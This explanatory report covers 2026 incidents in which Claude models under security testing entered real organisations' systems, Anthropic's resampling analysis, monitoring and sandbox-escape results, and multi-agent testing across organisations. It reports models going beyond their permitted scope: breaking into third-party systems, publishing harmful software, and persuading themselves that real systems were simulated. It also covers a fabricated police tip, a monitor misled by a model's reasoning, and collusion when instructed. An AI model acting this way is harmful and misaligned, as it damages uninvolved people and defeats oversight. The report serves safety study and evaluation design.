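In 2026, Claude models broke into the live systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic, which develops the models, shared the running of some of its tests with another company, and the break-ins happened because for months neither company noticed that their parts of the test did not match. The tests were meant to take place before the models were connected to another organisation's infrastructure, but they connected the models to organisations that did not know a test was under way.

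### One test, two organisations

The tests measured how well a model can attack computer systems, so that Anthropic could choose suitable safeguards before release. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret information, called the flag, in a fictional company's network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, supplied the network, while Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt containing its instructions.

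According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models, which would have hidden what the underlying model could do.

Irregular's environment did have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until July.

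The prompt and the internet access could each have passed an inspection separately. In a sealed network, the prompt would have been accurate, and a model that searched everywhere for the flag would have found only Irregular's machines. Internet access can also be appropriate, since some tests need it and their prompts can say which systems to leave alone. Together, the two put real companies within reach of a model that had instructions to attack and a written assurance that its surroundings were simulated.

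One fictional company's name matched the domain name of an active website. This would not have mattered in a sealed network, but with the connection open, a model searching for the fictional company could find the real one.

This was an interaction effect, but it was much easier to find in advance than the one behind the 2010 market crash. Someone could have found it by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment, without needing a rival's confidential software. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped to reveal the problem.

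### Four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

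The review had missed a set of records that Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, of about 481 million transcripts from training, security tests and other evaluations. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

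| Model | Runs | Problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model could not get the flag from the intended target | Entered a real company's system and took user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Anthropic is unsure what the intended solution was | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
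| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Entered a third party's system and read one person's private information | The model used up its token allowance |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The target machine had a 24-hour limit, so a long run could outlast it and leave the model with nothing legitimate to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to give up. The command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own software, and the model tried seven more times during the run.

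Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. This rate is a poor guide to how a model would behave when it has an open connection and an exercise it cannot finish, because few of the runs may have combined the two.

### How the models responded to signs of reality

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users, but carried on. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site. Researchers later restarted the run at various points and asked whether the company was real. The model answered yes 89 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of the time it also said it was authorised to enter the company's system. When asked who had authorised it, the model said every time that nobody had.

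Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was not real, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the software to check it, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. About 600 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped the attack.

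### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their environment, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated. The newest of the three models had stopped by itself, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better.

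By September, Anthropic was also blaming two faults in the models, though it still said that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. One fault was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

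Researchers took each response that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed it, out of context, to a separate copy of the model, which judged whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but seldom did so while pursuing its task.

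This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked directly whether the system was real, and they had not been told in a prompt that everything was simulated. A person who had been told this might also mistake a real web page for a good imitation.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately switched on internet access, also makes the purely operational explanation less convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Across 122 runs with several models, the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Record, the institute said its test design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

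### Changing one piece of evidence at a time

The strongest evidence for the new explanation came from resampling. Researchers choose a point in the record of a run, restart the model from there many times and count how often it takes a particular action. They then change one piece of evidence in the record, repeat the restarts and compare the counts.

Suppose the hospital purchasing agent has sent the same order twice after a slow reply. A researcher restarts it 100 times from just before the second order, and it resends the order 80 times. The researcher then adds a confirmation from the ordering system that it received the first order, and repeats the test. If the agent now resends the order only five times, it probably did so originally because it mistakenly believed the first order had been lost. If it still resends the order about 80 times, that belief does not explain the duplicates,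 and clearer confirmations are unlikely to prevent them.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the harmful software. With the original evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of the restarts. When the researchers added technical signs that the internet was real, that figure rose to 88 per cent. But the share of restarts in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had been acting because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that share should have fallen.

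Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when the researchers inserted a blunter statement that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. It never published the software by its original route, but in 22 per cent of restarts it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

For Opus 4.7, authorisation mattered more than reality, as the next table shows.

| Evidence added to the record | Any contact with the real company's system | Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
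|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Since Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, it is not surprising that more proof made little difference.

Resampling also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account, that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the restarts. Anthropic does not know how closely the model's later decisions are linked. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were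 closely linked, it might never stop.

Another experiment suggests that the models tended to continue with what they were already doing. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since then.

Resampling also has limits. A model restarted partway through a run has already taken harmful actions, which may make it more likely to continue. A second Claude model imitated the outside systems' responses in longer continuations, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activity for signs of unstated doubt, but regards those results as only weak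 evidence.

### Testing newer models in a replica

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how its newer models would behave from the start of a run. In the closest replication, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted systems, on a realistic but simulated internet. An automated auditor simulated the outside world. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

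A second set of tests used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated area where it runs. In November, Anthropic reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

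| Model | Severely harmful action in the replicated exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks | Use of outside credentials or files in the November test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | not reported |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | not tested | not tested | 3.1% |

The newer models did better than Mythos 5 in every test they took, so the improvement is probably real. How often they would misbehave on a host's systems is much less certain. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the September tests, but used something from outside it in about a fifth of the November scenarios. A host that had seen only the first result might have expected the model never to cross such a boundary.

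Anthropic warns against reading the 82, 31 and 33 per cent figures as forecasts. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often live use produces an impossible task with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Extra runs would not show whether they would have held back on the real internet or made the same mistake as Mythos 5.

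These models seemed to behave worse when they believed they were being tested, because they treated harm in a simulation as acceptable. A test could therefore overstate the danger posed by a model that can reliably tell simulations from live systems. If a model can't tell them apart, the same habit is dangerous after connection, since the model may mistake a customer's real system for a simulation.

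### Why the pre-release tests missed it

Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults. In one business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. But Anthropic had never given a model a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Models could solve ordinary exercises within those systems, so the exercises did not show what a model would do when it ran out of legitimate options.

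Anthropic's alignment tests gave little warning when the company chose between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. The first version practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on these tasks it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second did not have this training, and it also learned to ask fewer needless questions. It scored slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

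Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Researchers designed that measure after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

Anthropic has since added the replicated scenarios to its pre-release testing. It is also preparing tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together. These should catch a repeat of the same failure, but the company expects other gaps to remain.

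### Rules for evaluation partners

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them once it had new rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules.

By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, apart from a connection to the model itself. The partner should verify this before every evaluation. It should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

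Partners must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. This check is sensible, but it would not have helped two of the four models, which needed a way to stop when their targets disappeared during the run. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Partners should therefore also test that the model has a working way to end the exercise.

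Each prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants partners to phrase those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A misconfigured network would make the claim false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction would still apply.

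However, an instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough. The reminder given to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns, and the original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. That reminder came after the model had already begun acting harmfully, so a limit stated at the beginning might hold better. Even so, a host that can block an agent's access to a system should not rely on instructions alone to keep it out.

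The last rule requires live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, with an automatic stop if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews records afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. But the monitor missed the internal research model's attack when the reasoning was hidden, so hiding it does not solve the problem. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

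### The missing independent account

Almost everything public about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios in July that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most worrying case. It has not released the transcripts of the others.

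METR has agreed to investigate all four. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR wide access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own August report, so it cannot independently confirm what happened in the tests. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, but it described the scan as initial.

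### Ordinary websites used as test material

In October Anthropic reported more cases, most of which it found by extending its search beyond security tests. Some of the evaluations deliberately gave Claude internet access to test how well it handled everyday tasks on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world effect.

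In one test, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The model then found the real form and submitted it. As in the security exercises, the permitted method had failed and the model could still reach a live system.

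Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, made a different mistake. It was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted forms several times because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page. The instruction was clear and the websites worked normally. The hospital's duplicate orders had a similar cause, a wrong assumption about how the host booked them.

The US State Department has confirmed that it received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model and processed none of them, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

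The case that drew most attention was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about the killing. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

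The police department gave its own account before Anthropic published its report, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It said the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The department's system marked it as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived.

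The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its own safeguards did not make the fabrication less serious. Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch another one. Until Anthropic contacted them, the police had no reason to think their website had been part of a test.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company as saying it has dropped some public tests, moved others to offline versions and rebuilt the rest so they don't reach live sites. This protects outside organisations, but an offline copy of a government form will show how a model reacts to a missing confirmation page only if its builder thought to leave that page out.

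## Agents acting for different organisations

A tester can make an offline copy of a government form, but not of another company's agent, because that agent may run on an undisclosed model, follow private instructions and reply differently each time. A hospital can therefore test its own purchasing agent thoroughly and still know little about how that agent and a supplier's sales agent will behave together.

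### When tests of the parts support a claim about the whole

Engineers usually test the components of a large system first, then test the connections between them without repeating the earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies two conditions this approach relies on. Each component must behave in the assembled system much as it did in its own tests, so that engineers can trace any difference to the way they connected it. Engineers must also be able to work out how the whole system will behave from the behaviour of its parts and the specified interactions between them.

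Ordinary software can meet both conditions because its designers fix the interface in advance. If a payroll program sends a bank a file with a set layout, a tester can generate every type of file the layout permits. Agents instead exchange messages that one agent writes at run time and another interprets. The receiving agent may get messages unlike any in its tests, and nobody has a list of possible interactions from which to predict how the combined system will behave. An agent with a memory also changes as it works, so a month after passing a test it may behave differently.

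In one of the paper's scenarios, a military planning system assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines. Testing the agents individually could not reveal this fault, because it exists only once the plans are combined.

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents, not from field trials. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) with two models that each complied with an attacker less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who used the two together obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. Agents that are trying to cooperate may do much better, but the experiment shows that a combined system can fail often even when each part rarely fails.

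### How the number of tests grows

Suppose a hospital, a supplier, a courier and a payment company each run one agent, and each agent has five configurations that differ in their model, instructions or tools. Testing each configuration separately takes 20 tests, but testing every combination takes 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A fifth organisation with five configurations would raise that to 3,125.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of configurations instead of every full combination. The four agents have 150 pairs, and one test covers six of them, so 25 well-chosen tests are enough. These tests could miss a failure that requires three particular configurations at once. Such failures may be rare, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for agents.

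Agents also vary from run to run, so testers must repeat each test. If a combination fails in 2 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. Testing all 625 combinations this way would take nearly 94,000 runs. Detecting a change between versions takes even more runs. A tester needs about 430 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

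These figures assume the runs are independent. Agents that carry memories from one run to the next may repeat the same mistakes, in which case the tester needs more runs. Published research often falls short of this standard. Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), who found that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

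### One governing organisation, several or none

Who can run such tests depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute set out three arrangements in a 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. They classify a system by the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance.

| Arrangement | Example | Basis for trusting another agent | Who can test the whole system |
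|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent | A company's internal help desk | The organisation configured the agent itself | That organisation |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | The shared agreement and whoever enforces it | The participants together |
| Open environment: no common authority | An agent dealing with strangers' agents on the web | Verified credentials, if there are any | Nobody, because the participants keep changing |

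The Australian government's summary of the report compares federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. Companies that connect their agents would also need shared rules, along with common technical systems for exchanging messages and checking identities.

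An organisation can go from controlling every agent in a system to controlling only its own without noticing. For example, a company might build a customer service agent for people and test it with people, and customers might then start sending their own agents to interact with it.

Few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another by mid-2026, according to Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human. Most evidence about agents with different owners therefore comes from simulations.

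### What changes at the boundary

When two organisations connect their agents, neither can inspect the other's instructions, model or memory. Each also keeps its own logs, so if an order goes wrong, investigators may have two partial records that they cannot join. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each organisation signs its own entries. A signature commits the organisation to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true.

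This lack of visibility also means that two companies may unknowingly use the same model, or models with the same weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A hospital that relies on the supplier's agent to catch its own agent's mistakes may therefore get less protection than it expects.

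Agents can also affect one another through a shared resource without exchanging a message. Suppose five companies' agents request prices from a shipping service that can handle 10,000 requests a day. Each company tests its own agent and sees no problem with the 3,000 requests it makes a day, but together the agents make 15,000. Waymo's cars, which were copies of one system, overloaded their remote assistants in a similar way, but these agents may have nothing in common except the shipping service.

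Better planning by one company may not solve this. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language models that shared a resource such as a fishery usually exhausted it quickly, even though they could have used it sustainably. If one company limits its agent's use, the other agents can take what it leaves. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend quotas or prices that the shared system enforces.

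Mistakes are also harder to undo between organisations. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the transaction. Here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to catch the mistake.

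### One deadline with two meanings

Two organisations may attach different meanings to the same field, and Reid and colleagues give "deadline" as an example. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent orders forty boxes of gloves with a deadline of 14 March, meaning that the gloves must arrive by then. If the supplier's agent treats the deadline as the last day for dispatch and the courier takes three days, the gloves could arrive as late as 17 March.

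Both agents have passed their tests. The hospital's staff understand "deadline" to mean the delivery date, so they built a simulated supplier that treated it that way. The supplier, however, marked a test order as correct if it left the warehouse by the deadline.

Gloves sent by 11 March arrive on time, but those sent on 12, 13 or 14 March arrive late. If the supplier's agent is equally likely to dispatch the gloves on any of the ten days from 5 to 14 March, 30 per cent of orders will be late once the hospital and the supplier connect their agents, although neither organisation recorded a late order in its own tests. A short pilot might not reveal the problem either, because the chance that five orders all arrive on time is 0.7^5, or about one in six.

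A standard message format would not catch the mistake if it checked only that the deadline field contained a valid date. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents confirm the terms before they commit. That would help only if the agents restated the terms in different words, such as "the gloves will leave our warehouse by 14 March", because a reply of "Deadline of 14 March confirmed" would still be ambiguous.

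The simplest solution is to replace the deadline with two fields, one for dispatch and one for delivery, and define both in the agreement between the organisations. This takes very little work, but someone has to notice first that the deadline is ambiguous.

### How a joint evaluation works

A joint evaluation is one way to notice it. Each organisation enters the agent it plans to deploy, with the model, instructions and tools that agent will use in deployment. One participant, a marketplace operator or a neutral body can host the test. Unlike a trading firm's conformance test, a joint evaluation runs all the participants' agents together.

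The shared test environment should contain the message formats and identity checks that the agents will use after connection, as well as simulated money, stock and deliveries. It also needs to record each agent's actions and their results. For the glove order, the simulation must continue until the goods arrive, because both agents would pass if it stopped when they agreed on the order.

Testers can then introduce faults. They might delay a reply, return contradictory stock figures, disconnect an agent or add one that sends malicious instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend long runs because some problems appear only after agents have adapted to one another.

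Before the test, the organisations must agree on what their terms mean and what counts as a failure. A supplier might consider an order successful when it leaves the warehouse, while the hospital might consider it successful only when it arrives. The organisations also need to decide who can see the logs, how to settle disputes, how to report later incidents and which changes will require a new test. Reid and colleagues think the agreement should make participation compulsory. Otherwise, a company that benefits from a failure might not take part. Sellers, for example, would benefit if their agents learned to keep prices high.

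Secrecy is a serious obstacle to testing the agents together. The instructions for the hospital's agent may include the highest price it can pay. Even if the hospital keeps those instructions private and lets the agents exchange only messages, a supplier that bargains with the agent hundreds of times in a test might work out the limit. Using false prices would protect the hospital but make the test less realistic.

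Competitors can sometimes cooperate without revealing everything. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Those banks all wanted to stop fraud, whereas organisations whose agents bargain against one another will be more reluctant to reveal how their agents behave, even though a joint test could be especially useful in that case.

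Later changes can also make an assessment out of date. Richard and colleagues recommend reopening an assessment whenever an agent joins or leaves, or when the structure of the system changes. If five organisations each make one such change a month, there will be a change about every six days on average, so a joint test that took two weeks would usually be out of date before it finished. The organisations could use a shorter test for small changes, but they would have to trust one another to say which changes were small.

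When a joint test is impossible, an organisation can simulate the other agents. Reid and colleagues suggest it might use copies of its own agent, but warn that this is less reliable than testing the real ones. Copies of the hospital's agent would all treat a deadline as a delivery date, so the test would not reveal that the supplier's agent interprets it differently.

### Simulation and the safety factor

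Reid and colleagues' 2025 report on agents inside one organisation treats simulation as the main tool for testing several agents before deployment. It also explains that the results may not carry over to live use, because simulations often use simple games, tidy data and short runs. An agent that shares fairly in a game may behave differently in a complicated negotiation, and two agents that work well together for ten messages may not do so for a thousand.

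Adding detail does not always solve this. A simulated supplier may look realistic but still reply faster or have more stock than the real one. As the simulation becomes more complex, the tester has more details to match to a particular host.

The 2025 report recommends stressing the system, for example by withholding information from one agent, because ordinary runs seldom reveal rare failures. It also suggests rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If the failure rate then changes sharply, a rate measured with only one wording is not a reliable forecast.

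A tester can multiply the simulated failure rate by Reid and colleagues' safety factor to allow for some of the remaining uncertainty. If 12 of the hospital's 2,000 simulated orders fail, the simulated rate is 0.6 per cent, and a safety factor of 3 gives an expected live rate of 1.8 per cent. If the hospital places 500 orders a day, it should have enough staff to deal with nine failures a day instead of three.

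A safety factor of 3 is hard to justify, because Reid and colleagues do not say how to calculate the factor. The simulation had 12 failures in 2,000 orders, a rate of 0.6 per cent, but chance could have made that figure too low. The true failure rate in simulation could plausibly be as high as 1.05 per cent, which is 1.75 times the measured rate. A factor of 3 would then allow the live rate to be only about 1.7 times the simulation's true rate.

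A record of earlier forecasts would better justify the choice of factor. If the hospital had simulated ten similar connections and the live failure rate had never exceeded four times the simulated rate, it would have some reason to choose a factor of 4. Even then, the factor could easily be too small. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, a factor of 3 would have been enough for lies about tools, hateful content and made-up facts, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast.

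OpenAI could compare its forecasts with its own live data, but a hospital connecting to a new supplier may have no comparable record, because organisations seldom publish their agents' failures. A safety factor would have missed the late gloves, as it would have the double order.

### Experiments with agents that have different owners

Researchers have begun to build simulated markets for such agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source project from Microsoft, customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, sometimes negotiate, and make purchases, while the businesses' agents respond. Researchers can use invented customers and businesses to measure how much each side gains and whether the agents are biased or easy to manipulate.

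An organisation could adapt a market like this to its own industry and test its agent there before connecting it to a real market. It could then see how its agent deals with agents that other people designed, though these might still differ from the ones its customers and competitors use.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of work. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, software releases, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agent worked for a separate person or organisation, had its own private documents and tools, and ran in an isolated container. The agents could communicate only by messages through a central hub.

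The researchers scored each run by checking what had happened in each agent's environment, whether the final result was correct, and whether each agent had served the party it represented. If an agent said it had no access to a document, for example, they could check whether this was true.

Agents often failed to ask for information that another agent held. Whether they asked depended mainly on how the researchers worded the task. The lead agent usually made contact when the instructions named the missing documents and the agent that held them, but it often worked alone when the instructions did not mention that anything was missing, even though it had a directory of the other agents. In one legal case, an agent reported that it had not been given an expert's report, although another agent had the report and could have been contacted.

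The researchers also found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations. One agent accepted text that another had quoted from websites and reported four sources with no contradictions, without opening any of them. In the glove example, an agent that behaved this way would accept the supplier's confirmation of the deadline without checking the delivery date with the courier.

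An evaluation that checks only the outcome can miss a failure by one agent. In a dispute over a service outage, the customer's and vendor's agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

In 73 of the 175 valid agreements in the contract negotiations (42 per cent), different terms could have made one side better off without harming the other. Across 180 runs, teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two.

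These results help identify what can go wrong, but not forecast how often it will happen at a particular host. The researchers chose scenarios to expose failures, and relied partly on automated analysis that may have missed some. They generally ran each model in software designed for it, so they could not fully separate the model's effects from the software's. They also set up every agent themselves, whereas real companies would have stronger reasons to keep secrets and might also have stronger reasons to check what another company's agent told them.

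### Whether markets and protocols can replace joint tests

Companies already trade with thousands of others without testing how their staff work together. Contracts define what each side must do, payment systems check who is paying, and courts settle disputes. Similar arrangements for agents could require far fewer tests than joint evaluations. If 50 organisations adopt one protocol (a shared set of rules for how their agents communicate and trade), each can test its agent against the protocol once, for a total of 50 tests instead of the 1,225 needed to test every pair of organisations.

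Some of this infrastructure already exists. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase.

The best evidence for this approach comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auction. The rules awarded the item to the highest authorised bid, and deceptive buyers lost to honest ones that bid the most they could. Nobody had to detect the deception or inspect an agent's instructions. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 crash had the same advantage.

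However, a protocol that only carries messages has much less effect. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the agents' communication protocol with a direct relay, the results did not change systematically. The content of the messages mattered more. In one software release, the security agent flagged a malicious package and told the other agents to block it, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The protocol delivered the warning but did not enforce it. A rule that automatically stopped the release would have prevented the failure.

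Markets can also produce harmful results while every participant follows the protocol. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no direct means of communicating. They were not language models, but agents could learn the same strategy. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some models colluded in almost every simulated market when their instructions suggested it, while others consistently refused. None colluded without such a suggestion, though they might after competing for longer in a real market.

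Reputation systems, another common proposal, depend on agents having lasting identities. Technical standards for such identities exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues the identities to agents in open environments. An agent with a poor record could therefore return under a new name.

Protocols work best against failures that their designers already know about. Separate fields for dispatch and delivery would prevent the glove problem for every hospital and supplier that used them, but someone would first have to discover the problem, either in a joint test or after a late delivery. Protocols and joint tests therefore work better together, at least where organisations know in advance whom they will deal with.

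An agent that trades with strangers has to rely on protocols and strict limits, because there is nobody to arrange a test with. The hospital could cap the value of each order and pay only when the goods arrive. If the supplier's agent misread the deadline, the hospital would keep its money until the delivery came, but its wards could still run out of gloves.

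## Hazard analysis of a coding agent before it is given access

If a hospital and a supplier cannot test their systems together, they can use hazard analysis to work out on paper how one system might disrupt the other. They need accurate descriptions of both systems to do this.

With older methods, engineers mostly look for parts that break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and look for the combinations of failures that would cause it. These methods can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe one on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries moved the parked cars, the devices disabled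 them as designed, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

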